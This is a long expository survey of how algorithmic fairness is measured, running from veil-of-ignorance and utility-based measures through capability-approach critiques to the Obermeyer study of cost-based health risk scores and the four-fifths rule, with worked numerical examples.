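In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, also from 2018, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues objected that looking only at equality leaves out how much people get. They asked which program someone who dislikes risk would choose if they knew they would be one of the people it decides about, but not which one. Their measure raises each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and takes the average, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone with less. Their main example compares four programs that affect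 five people. The last column uses a power of one half (the square root).

| Program | Benefits | Average benefit | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and equal | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| Low and unequal | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| High and equal | 1 for everyone | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| High and unequal | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.996 |

When two programs have the same average benefit, the more equal one ranks higher. But the program with high, unequal benefits ranks above the one with low, equal benefits, although someone who cared only about equality would choose the equal one. Four of the five people do much better under the unequal program, and the fifth loses only 0.02.

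Heidari and colleagues credit the veil of ignorance to Rawls, but their version is closer to Harsanyi's, because the person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. Rawls's priority for the worst off corresponds to the limiting case where the person's dislike of risk is infinite.

One condition behind the measure is that multiplying everyone's benefits by the same number must not change which program is better, but adding the same number to everyone's benefits can change it. If the measure sums the square roots of the benefits, a program that gives two people 0.3 each ranks above one that gives them 0 and 1. If everyone gets 1 more, the order reverses, and benefits of 1 and 2 rank above 1.3 each. In one of their tests, Heidari and colleagues define benefit as the predicted value minus the true value, plus 1. That added 1 can affect which program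 counts as fairer, even though it looks like a technical convenience.

Their values for COMPAS also contain a moral view, that benefit depends on whether people are treated better or worse than the facts warrant. A defendant whom the program classifies correctly gets 1, whether the prediction is favorable or not. A defendant wrongly classified as a future offender gets 0, and one wrongly classified as safe gets 1.5. If the bank's auditor used these values, Group A would average 0.85 and Group B 0.95. Group B would now be ahead because its 18 defaulters would count as people who got more than they were due. These values are plausible for a defendant who goes free, but they poorly describe the benefit to a borrower who ends up in debt.

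Heidari and colleagues trained programs to be as accurate as possible while keeping the average above some minimum. Raising the minimum reduced both accuracy and inequality between individuals. With the COMPAS data, it also closed the gap between racial groups in how often the program wrongly gave someone an unfavourable prediction, but this was because nearly everyone was getting a favourable one. The measure is always highest when every person gets the best possible prediction. It doesn't count harm to anyone else, so it has to be balanced against accuracy.

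### What a different decision would have led to

Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, count the decision-maker's costs as well as the decision subject's benefits. They also replace averages with a threshold. An outcome is good for someone if their benefit reaches a minimum level, and the groups should have equal chances of a good outcome. This prevents a few extreme cases from dominating the result, although Blandin and Kash also offer a version with averages.

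Blandin and Kash tested the idea by comparing men and women in German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records. The data assign a cost of 1 to refusing a good applicant and 5 to approving a bad one. Blandin and Kash assumed that applicants share the lender's interests, so they used the negatives of these costs as the applicants' benefits, and they counted every outcome except default as good. When they measured fairness by approval rates or true positive rates, the results from the six programs they tested suggested that a lender must accept higher costs to be fairer. With the new measure, the programs with lower costs were also fairer, and Blandin and Kash concluded that no trade-off was necessary.

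Much of this result comes from defining a good outcome as avoiding default. In the lending example, 94 applicants in Group A and 82 in Group B avoid default. If the bank approves only 40 people in Group B, 94 applicants in each group avoid default, and the policy is perfectly fair by this measure. But the measure then counts refusal as a good outcome even for the 22 people in Group B who were refused and would have repaid. A bank that refused everyone would also be perfectly fair by this measure. The measure suits someone who thinks default is so harmful that little else about a loan matters.

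Their second idea concerns who has a claim. The standard true positive rate counts people who turn out to be qualified, but sometimes the decision itself affects how they turn out. A judge who detains someone may prevent a crime or cause one later. This can hide unfairness. Suppose each of two groups has 40 defendants who won't reoffend whatever happens and 20 who will reoffend only if the judge releases them.

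| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, out of the 40 who are safe either way | 30 | 20 |
| Released, out of the 20 who reoffend only if released | 0 | 20 |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 40 |
| Share of these whom the judge released | 50% | 50% |

The judge treats the groups equally by the standard measure, but a safe defendant has a 75 percent chance of release in Group 1 and a 50 percent chance in Group 2. The judge has hidden this difference by detaining all of Group 1's risky defendants. Because they are in jail, they don't reoffend, so they count as qualified people who were detained.

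Blandin and Kash instead count someone as qualified if some available decision would have been good for both sides. In this example, a good outcome for both sides means that the defendant goes free and commits no crime, so only the 40 safe defendants in each group qualify, and the gap between 75 and 50 percent is visible. But the auditor has to know what detained people would have done if they had been free. Researchers can estimate this from similar people who were released, but they can't observe it directly, just as a bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

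The framework also applies to decisions that involve no prediction, and there too the choice of benefit can determine whether an outcome counts as good or bad. Blandin and Kash examined two proposed maps of Chicago's 50 electoral wards. Voters' benefit could be defined as living in a racially balanced ward or as living among people of their own race. If one group makes up 80 percent of a ward, its members do badly by the first definition and well by the second. Blandin and Kash preferred the second, because if every ward were perfectly balanced, one group could win a narrow majority in all of them.

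### Looking at the trade-offs before choosing

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) give the decision-maker and the decision subjects separate utilities and add a social planner who cares about how benefits are spread between groups. They calculate the best available combinations of profit and fairness and let the people involved choose among them, rather than fixing a fairness requirement in advance.

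Their results for German Credit show why the order matters. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest gap in average benefit between men and women, while a Rawlsian one follows maximin. When the lender could use a different rule for each group, it could meet the Rawlsian aim and keep about 98 percent of its maximum gain, but removing the gap left it with less than 75 percent. A lender told only that fairness is expensive might have rejected both aims. Gupta and colleagues also found that the policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal true positive rates were often poor when judged by benefits and profits.

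For the borrowers they used +10, −5, −1 and 0, the values on which approving fewer people harms Group B. They describe these numbers as illustrations and accept that people may dispute them. They also tried giving women a higher benefit from a repaid loan, and found similar patterns in whether making some decisions at random helps. This check does not show that a verdict about which group is worse off, or which policy would help it, would stay the same with different numbers.

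Randomising can help an egalitarian because a mixture of two unequal policies may be equal. Suppose one rule leaves women 0.2 ahead on average and another leaves men 0.2 ahead. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose the rule, the expected gap is zero. Gupta and colleagues tested randomised policies in which the chance of approval rose gradually with the applicant's score instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a threshold. They rated the results from 0 to 1, with higher values when the lender had better combinations of profit and fairness to choose from. When an egalitarian planner used a single rule for both groups, randomising raised this value from 0.01 to 0.30 on new data from Home Credit, a larger set of loan records. On German Credit it rose from 0.18 to 0.35 with the data used to select the policies, but only from 0.29 to 0.31 with new data. A Rawlsian planner gained almost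 nothing from randomising on any of the five datasets.

A lender who randomises will sometimes approve one applicant and refuse another with the same score. Group averages don't show this, and the person refused may well feel that an equal average doesn't make the refusal fair. Gupta and colleagues point out that institutions already use lotteries to break ties, and suggest limiting the randomness to applicants for whom the program's predictions are least certain.

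## Can an automated system be judged by people's capabilities?

A utility matrix gives the same value to two borrowers who repay, even if one drives to work in a new van and the other has to spend the loan on a wheelchair. Sen would ask what each of them can now do. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that computer scientists have mostly ignored this question, and that Sen's criticism of Rawls therefore also applies to their fairness measures. Other researchers have tried to include capabilities when they assess software, but so far they have made more progress in defining what people should be able to do than in finding out whether they can do it.

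### From primary goods to predictive accuracy

Lundgard judges measures by two criteria, sensitivity and publicity. A sensitive measure reflects differences between people and between the conditions they live in. Publicity mattered to Rawls and Pogge too. Lundgard argues that how well a measure meets these criteria depends on whether a single number can express it and on whether it concerns something people value for its own sake or only as a means to other things.

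| Kind of measure | Can be a single number? | Concerns a means? | Sensitive? | Publicly checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as income | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Common machine-learning measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Perhaps |

Income is easy to compare because it is a single number, but it is only a means. Lundgard thinks a program's accuracy and error rates are similar. Analysts can easily compare them between groups, but people care about them only because of how the program's output affects their lives. Lundgard argues that if these measures share the features that make income insensitive, they will be insensitive too.

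Lundgard claims only that machine-learning measures resemble Rawls's list of primary goods. The list is broad, while a machine-learning measure usually covers one narrow quantity, which makes it more like income alone. Sen's criticism should therefore apply more strongly to such a measure than to Rawls's list.

Lundgard's first case concerns job websites, which use algorithms to find promising candidates and send them timed online tests. Suppose a site tries to counteract discrimination by sending more tests to groups that employers have often rejected. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns the text on a screen into speech or braille. If the test doesn't work with a screen reader, sending it to more blind candidates won't help them. Even a compatible test may put them at a disadvantage if it measures speed, because navigating a website can take longer with a screen reader.

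Some invented figures show what the site would miss.

| Out of 100 candidates | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the test | 50 | 80 |
| Receive it and can complete it | 45 | 8 |

Anyone who counts the tests will conclude that the site favours blind candidates.

The second case is about phone software that suggests the next word as someone types. Such software is often less accurate for African American English than for standard American English because it has learned from fewer examples of that dialect. In 2018 Hashimoto and colleagues tried to correct this with Rawls's difference principle. They treated accuracy as a resource and trained a program to maximize it for the group that had the least.

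Lundgard doubts that more accuracy would necessarily benefit speakers of the dialect. They might welcome it, since phones often mark their words as misspelt. But some people speak a dialect partly to resist the dominant culture, and they might find a company's imitation of it insulting. Hashimoto's team asked anonymous online workers to rate the program as if they spoke one dialect or the other, so the ratings don't show what actual speakers want.

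### Does Sen's criticism carry over?

A single number can reveal unfairness. The share of blind candidates who can complete the test does so immediately, at 8 percent against 45, while a long list of resources, such as tests, help pages and job alerts, could miss it completely. It is more important to check what people can do with the things they receive than to avoid using a single number. In this case the check is also fairly simple, so a measure can be sensitive without losing much publicity.

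Tests are more like resources than accuracy is, because a candidate receives a test. An accuracy of 80 percent describes how often the program's suggestions are right across a whole group, so nobody receives or uses it. Lundgard admits that it is "not entirely clear" whether people can possess or use such quantities, and relies on the way researchers talk about "allocating" them.

A defender of resources might say that the blind and sighted candidates never had equal resources, because only the sighted ones received a test they could use. But to establish this, someone first has to find out what blind people can do with the test, as with Pogge's silent traffic signals.

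The dialect case is less clearly about capability. If speakers dislike the suggestions, they lose some enjoyment, and a welfarist can count that loss as easily as Sen can. A complaint about capability would be that the phone makes it harder to write in their own dialect, or that they can't switch the suggestions off. Lundgard's proposals for this case include both an enjoyable experience, which designers could measure through ratings, and the ability to contest or customise the predictions. Adapted preferences could distort the ratings, because someone whose phone has always corrected their dialect may no longer mind.

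Lundgard concedes that Hashimoto's team applied the difference principle to accuracy instead of primary goods, and without the principles of equal liberty and fair opportunity, to which Rawls gave priority. It is also doubtful that a theory meant for a society's main institutions applies to a texting app. Lundgard therefore concludes only that the team misapplied the theory, and leaves open whether the theory is flawed. So the case adds nothing to Sen's objection to Rawls, but it does support the view that designers who borrow a rule for distributing something still need a reason to think that people want more of it.

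### Letting the people affected choose the measure

As an alternative, Lundgard describes a process in five steps, adapted from work by Murphy and Gardoni.

1. The designers and the people whom the system affects decide together which capabilities are relevant.
2. They choose indicators for each capability, which may be figures, ratings or written testimony.
3. They convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, unless they prefer to leave it in words.
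4. They combine the indicators, for example by averaging them.
5. The designers revise the system until everyone reaches a minimum level, and then raise the minimum.

For the job site, Lundgard suggests that the capabilities might include completing the test and contacting a human recruiter. The indicators could be whether candidates submit the test without reporting difficulties and whether the site offers customer support. Neither directly measures a capability. Submitting the test is an achievement, so the first indicator doesn't distinguish a candidate who loses interest in the job from one who can't use the test. The second records only access, since a support line may exist but go unanswered. To learn more, the site would have to ask people why they gave up.

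Averaging in the fourth step can also hide a very low score. Suppose blind candidates score 0.1 for completing the test, 1 for contacting a recruiter and 1 for understanding the result. Their average is 0.7, so the site passes if the minimum is 0.6, although hardly any of them can complete the test. Lundgard insists that a capability measure must have several values, and quotes Nussbaum's view that no single standard can cover them all. A separate minimum for each capability would fit that view better than an average.

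Lundgard offers two ways to satisfy publicity. People could accept a less strict standard for the sake of better lives, or they could treat the measure as public because they chose it democratically. The second suggestion confuses legitimacy with verification. A fair discussion may make a measure legitimate, but it doesn't help an outsider check whether the company has scored its own site honestly.

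Critics of the capability approach worry that a company will hold such discussions and then do as it likes. Following Robeyns, Lundgard answers that the approach can include a theory of power. That is true, but it leaves open who could force the company to listen. Lundgard responds more convincingly to the complaint about expense, arguing that machine learning is a rich industry and that any serious attempt to show that a system benefits people will take time and money. Lundgard accepts that this argument is weaker for a charity with a small budget.

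Some defenders of Rawls reply that his full theory, with its prior principles and ordinary welfare programmes, could deal with both cases. Lundgard thinks this is possible, but doubts that the whole theory suits a job site. Lundgard also maintains that machine-learning measures resemble resources, while allowing that they may be something else. Lundgard cites the Human Development Index as evidence that people can put capabilities into practice, but the evidence is weak because the index mostly records achievements and income.

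### Adjusting the benefit or the need

Designers can make smaller changes to the measures they already use. Baumann and colleagues, for example, would allow a separate utility matrix for each group. These matrices account for conversion factors only as a group average, so they don't measure what any individual borrower can do.

Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, go further and allow each person to value each resource differently. Their metamodel is a general notation for defining fairness in terms of people, resources and the attributes of both. One of their definitions averages these individual values within each group and requires the averages to be about equal. They argue that this prevents envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, but their own loan example is a counterexample. The bank approves two of the three applicants in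 each of two groups, so the approval rates are equal. But it refuses a qualified applicant in one group and approves two people with the same qualification in the other, so the refused applicant has reason to envy them.

Mendez and Kampik also define *equity* as everyone receiving at least what they need, and *strict equity* as everyone receiving exactly what they need. In the earlier example, Sen's disabled person, A, shares 100 units of income with B and needs a wheelchair that costs 30. If each needs 35 units for everything else, A needs 65 in total and B needs 35.

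| Income of A and B | Equal amounts? | Does everyone get what they need? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Yes | No |
| 65 and 35 | No | Yes |

With these figures, applying equity leads to the division that a capability theorist would favour. A designer who measures need this carefully has already completed most of the steps needed to measure capability.

The difficulty is setting the figure for need. Mendez and Kampik use Australia's child care subsidy as an example. In their model, a family with one child and an income of up to A$83,280 a year receives 90 percent of A$400 a week, or A$360. The share falls by one percentage point for every further A$5,000, so a family earning A$183,280 receives 70 percent, or A$280. They define a family's need as the amount this formula pays, so the scheme meets every family's need exactly as long as the government pays what it has promised.

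Carers charge different amounts depending on where they are and how qualified they are, but the subsidy formula considers only income. A family in a town with no child care places could receive its full subsidy and still have nobody to look after the child. The measure concerns access to money, so it would not show whether the parents were able to find care or had found it.

Designers can also combine several measures by giving each a weight. Suppose a measure scores 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. If equality has a weight of 0.6 and equity 0.4, the 50/50 division scores 0.6 and the 65/35 division scores 0.4. Swapping the weights reverses the order, so whoever sets them decides whether A can afford the wheelchair. Mendez and Kampik's notation makes the weights visible, which helps people challenge them, but it provides no reason for choosing one set over the other.

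### When does a program benefit someone?

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) try to define benefit in terms of capability from the start. They take Sen's capability set and add a separate term for social conditions such as roads, libraries and customs. They use Nussbaum's list for the basic capabilities and set a minimum for each. They also assume that people have their own considered values, which may have several dimensions that can't be combined on a single scale.

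In their view, a program may affect someone only if it leaves them at least one way of living that reaches all the minimums. For each of the best lives open to them before, it must also leave them one that is at least as good by their own values. A life counts as one of the best if no other available life is better in some respect and worse in none.

Suppose that Ruth, an older woman who lives alone, cares about safety and privacy, and that the minimum for each is 3 out of 10.

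| Way of living | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6 | 9 |
| In a care home | 9 | 5 |
| At home with a camera that her son can watch | 8 | 3 |

Her son installs the camera against her wishes, so she can no longer live at home without it. Both remaining options reach the minimums, so the camera meets the first condition. It fails the second because neither option is at least as good as her old life in both respects. Someone who measured only her safety at home would record an improvement from 6 to 8. London and Heidari describe a similar case as unjustified paternalism, because the relative acts on his own ranking of safety and privacy instead of hers.

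They also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone gives them a new option, but it may not improve anything they care about much. A meaningful benefit either raises someone's basic capabilities or helps them carry out their plans in life. For example, a program that plans meals and shopping could help a person with early dementia stay independent.

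Their formula for the second kind of meaningful benefit is narrower than their description of it. Suppose Ruth could instead wear a pendant that alerts her son only when she falls, with a score of 8 for safety and 7 for privacy. This gives her a new way to live as she wants and takes nothing away. But it offers less privacy than living at home without it and less safety than the care home. If "better" means at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, the pendant isn't better than either option, so the formula doesn't count it as assistance, even though Ruth might prefer it to both.

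London and Heidari allow the minimums to depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a very severe disability may be unable to reach the usual level of some capability whatever anyone does. This is reasonable, but it lets a designer lower the standard for the people Sen thought Rawls had neglected. The designer should first have to show that neither better technology nor changes to the person's surroundings would bring them up to the usual level.

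London and Heidari come closest to Sen's idea, since they judge people's options before anyone chooses between them. But to apply their model fully, a company would need to know every user's circumstances, options and considered values, and they provide definitions without a way to collect that data. They say they don't intend anyone to automate compliance with their conditions, and hope instead to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They also leave for later the question of whose interests should come first. A bank that can't lend to everyone would have to answer that question before using their model to choose between applicants.

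### What twelve people could do with health information

*CARE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, looks at what happens when people use a tool. It sets out a framework for assessing sources of information about reproductive health. Designers start from reproductive freedom and work backwards, asking which functionings it involves, which capabilities these require and what might prevent people from having them. Evaluators work in the opposite direction, from the tool to its effects on people's lives. The capabilities come from Nussbaum's list.

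Zhong and colleagues tried the framework with 12 people aged 18 to 62. Each researched one question, such as whether birth control causes depression, using Google, ChatGPT and Layla's Got You, a chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. They had up to ten minutes with each tool and then discussed what they had learned.

The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's list of sources gave some participants a sense of control because they could choose websites they trusted, but others found it too much to read. A non-binary participant who expected prejudice from doctors used the list to look for organisations that openly supported people like them. One participant trusted ChatGPT's clear, confident answers while admitting that they shouldn't, and another asked for sources to check. Layla's advice to see a doctor reassured one person, but another pointed out that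 it would be useless to someone who needed an answer immediately.

The study is too small to show how common these reactions are. Only three people researched each question, and the participants were highly educated and lived in the United States. The study also ended with the session, so it doesn't show whether anyone could later obtain contraception or see a doctor. Zhong and colleagues measured what people achieved during the session, such as finding an answer, and how able they felt to act on it. These are useful signs of capability, but someone can feel well informed and still have no clinic within reach.

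The researchers also had to decide which capability each reaction concerned. When Layla repeated itself, they recorded users' frustration as a constraint on Nussbaum's capability of "emotions". A designer might simply call Layla a bad chatbot. The capability labels are more useful where an ordinary usability test would give a misleading result, as when a user is satisfied with an answer they cannot check.

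Neophytou and Mitra (2026), in *Open, to What End?*, apply Sen's idea to search engines whose makers describe them as open. These makers usually mean that they have published code, data or models. Neophytou and Mitra would ask whether this enables different people to criticise the system, copy parts of it to build another, or help reshape it. They compare openness to a staircase that is there for everyone but that not everyone can climb. A company with a data centre can run a very large published model, while a community that wants a search engine in its own language may not be able to afford the computers.

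This is a good reason to treat publication as mere access. But Neophytou and Mitra propose no way to measure the capabilities, and a record of who had built a new search engine would show only achievements. They apply the idea to companies and communities as well as individuals. A community may gain the power to change a search engine while some of its members have no say in how it uses that power.

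### Advice that people can't follow

Chatbots that give personal advice have a related problem, because good advice depends on what the user is able to do. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work this out when the user doesn't explain it. It uses 400 messages from fictional people in more than 80 regions, based on conditions documented by United Nations agencies and human rights groups. The messages contain clues to the writer's situation but never state it. In one, a girl in Afghanistan, where the authorities bar girls over twelve from secondary school, describes watching her twin brother leave for school each morning.

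To check that the clues were sufficient, the researchers showed a random sample of 200 messages to people who knew the regions, and they correctly recognised the situation in 94.5 percent of the messages. Another language model then graded the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer advice. On a smaller set, its grades agreed well with those of human graders from the regions. The table shows some of the results.

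| Model | Understands the situation | Gives feasible advice | Suitable tone | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.03 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.38 | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.95 |

All 15 models scored lower on feasible advice than on understanding, by an average of 24 percent. The gap was only 5 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol, the best model tested. Models typically erred by assuming that the user could negotiate or that the authorities would help. They advised a Pakistani child in debt bondage at a brick kiln to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. They told a North Korean teenager who had found a suspicious device to contact the local authorities.

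The percentages are only a rough guide, since a 4 for understanding needn't represent the same quality as a 4 for feasibility. The comparison between tone and safety is also uneven, because the grader judged safety using the full hidden situation but the other qualities using only the constraints it could find in the message. Comparisons between models on the same scale are more reliable. For example, Claude-Opus-4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude-Sonnet-4.6 for feasibility but 0.09 lower for safety. A model can therefore improve at suggesting steps that people are able to take without improving at avoiding dangerous ones.

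Iranmanesh and colleagues call their feasibility score "Capability", but no real person's capability changes in the test. The score measures whether users would have access to advice that suits their circumstances, though someone who received excellent advice might still be unable to leave the brick kiln.

### Private facts and misleading averages

A job site can count the tests it sends without knowing anything about the candidates' health. To find out whether blind candidates can complete them, it has to know who is blind, and candidates may have good reasons not to tell an employer. Chatbots could infer people's circumstances instead of asking, as the models in HearsayBench had to do. But a program might infer from an ordinary request that someone is stateless, which that person may need to hide. The inference could lead to safer advice, but it could also lead to the person's arrest if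 the authorities obtained it.

Designers can sometimes avoid this by testing the system instead of its users. The job site could pay a group of people who use screen readers to try the test before sending it to anyone, and would then need no medical information about candidates. The results would also be better evidence of capability than completion figures from real applicants, because the testers would all be trying to finish, so none would fail by choice. This works less well when the obstacle lies outside the system. For example, a bank can't learn whether a borrower's home has room for a wheelchair by testing its website.

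Even with good data, averages can hide the differences between people that led Sen to capabilities. Suppose a search tool raises half of its users from 5 to 7 on a scale of control over information and lowers the other half from 5 to 3. The average stays at 5. Separate averages for men and women may also stay at 5 if the tool's effect depends on experience in judging sources. An auditor would learn more by counting the people who fall below a minimum for each capability and looking for what they have in common.

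But results for smaller categories are less reliable, and the individuals in them are easier to identify. Only three of HearsayBench's 400 messages have a lack of skills or literacy as the main obstacle. An auditor studying how a lending program affects blind borrowers with low incomes in one rural district might find two of them, and could hardly publish the result without revealing who they were.

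## Which measures do deployed systems and legal tests use?

The people who build a system have to decide what it will predict before anyone can compare its error rates between groups. The bank's program predicts repayment, so its true positive rate describes only how the bank treats people who would repay. If the prediction target is a poor measure of what matters, a metric based on it can look equal across groups even when the system treats people very unequally.

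Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing care to its sickest patients and finds them by predicting who will have high medical bills. Two groups, A and B, each include 20 seriously ill people, and only seriously ill people have high bills. People in Group B find it harder to see a doctor, so fewer of its seriously ill members have high bills.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill people | 20 | 20 |
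| Seriously ill people with high bills | 16 | 8 |
| People who get the extra care, all with high bills | 12 | 6 |
| Chance of care for people with high bills | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of care for seriously ill people | 60% | 30% |

An auditor who accepts the hospital's target will find equal true positive rates. Only someone who looks at medical records as well as bills will see the gap between 60 and 30 percent.

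### Predicting spending instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a similar case in American health care, a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the program prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

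Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the program's inputs and scores and knew what it was designed to predict, whereas outsiders can usually see only what such a program produces. They could also compare its scores with patients' medical records. The program used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year.

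| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average costs at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average costs in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

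The reason is that the hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for those with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other obstacles, such as transport, work, child care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which people often need after earlier care has failed or never happened.

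Medical spending measures the resources a health system has used on someone, so Sen's objection to resource measures applies to it. The program also treated past and expected spending as evidence of need. As a result, people who had received too little care looked healthier than they were and were less likely to get extra care.

Comparing total spending would not have revealed this. Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses. Someone who wanted equal spending per person might have concluded that the hospital was already favouring them.

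There were reasonable arguments for predicting costs. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, insurers record costs in the same way for everyone, and no single number measures health. The care programme was also partly meant to save money. But it saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

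### Changing the target

To test how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each program rated highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
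| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three programs were reasonably accurate by ordinary standards, even on outcomes they hadn't been trained to predict. But the proportion of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the third program as with the first. A developer who compared only accuracy could easily have treated the choice of program as a technical detail.

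In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the original program's cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure is higher than any in the table partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a program has to predict.

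Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2 percent, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked people at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with costs, keeping the same inputs and training method and adding no fairness requirement. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

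Being free of chronic illness is a functioning, so the new target moves from resources towards what Sen wanted to measure. But a count of conditions gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and it may miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. The approach also assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. A hospital that wanted to do the most good would have to predict how much the programme would help each person, which is harder.

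Later researchers have used the case to develop better checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that costs would have passed a conventional validation study as a target, because they reliably measure how much care people use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for spotting a biased target, using a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the same programs' inputs, which matter because a patient's previous bills may help predict the next ones while carrying over the effects of poor access to care.

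Some research still uses the older approach, however. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* concerns patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The researchers checked their cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs in each racial group. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed that check. These four papers develop methods and don't audit systems in use, so they don't show how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost.

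### Who gets a place when places are scarce?

Public agencies face a similar choice when they ration housing or help at school. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common methods. An agency can rank people by need and serve the highest category first, working down until places run out, or it can reserve a fixed share of places for each category. Moon and Guha use a simplified model rather than a particular agency's records, and assume that everyone within a category has the same chance of getting a place.

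An invented housing service illustrates the model. It has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two social groups, and an algorithm has sorted them into three levels of need.

| Level of need | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 25 | 75 |

If the service ranks people by need, the gap between the groups depends on how many places it has and how officials measure the gap.

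| Places | Group X housed | Group Y housed | Difference | Y's rate divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 0.89 |
| 100 | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 0.33 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 8 points | 0.11 |

The service is slightly more equal with 10 places than with 180 when measured by the difference in rates. It is far less equal when measured by the ratio, because members of Group X are nine times as likely to get a home. Moon and Guha find that under ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as resources shrink. In this example, it would be infinite if nobody in Group Y had high needs. A budget cut could therefore make the results of an unchanged algorithm look much less fair or slightly fairer, depending on the measure.

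Reserving places keeps the ratio steadier. If half the places go to people with high needs, 30 percent to those with medium needs and 20 percent to those with low needs, Group Y's rate is 0.47 times Group X's whether there are 100 places or 10. But with 50 places, this method would house only 25 of the 50 people with high needs, while ranking would house all 50.

Officials therefore have to decide whether to equalise people's chances of a home or reduce the most serious need. If the algorithm has measured need correctly, Group X's rate is higher because its members are worse off, and ranking may be fairer despite the unequal rates. If the algorithm resembles the hospitals' program and underestimates need in Group Y, the same unequal rates may indicate injustice. Officials cannot determine which is true from the difference or the ratio.

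### Legal tests based on selection rates

The *four-fifths rule*, a well-known test in American employment law, uses the ratio between groups' acceptance rates. It comes from 1978 guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work, applies to hiring procedures. As *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains, each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If 25 percent of women get job offers and that is the highest rate, at least 20 percent of men should get them.

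Suppose a program that screens job applications sends 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women to an interview. The selection rates are 30 and 22 percent, and the ratio is

22 / 30 = 0.73

This is below 0.8, which suggests that the program may be putting women at a disadvantage. If it had selected three more women, their rate would have been 24 percent and the ratio exactly 0.8.

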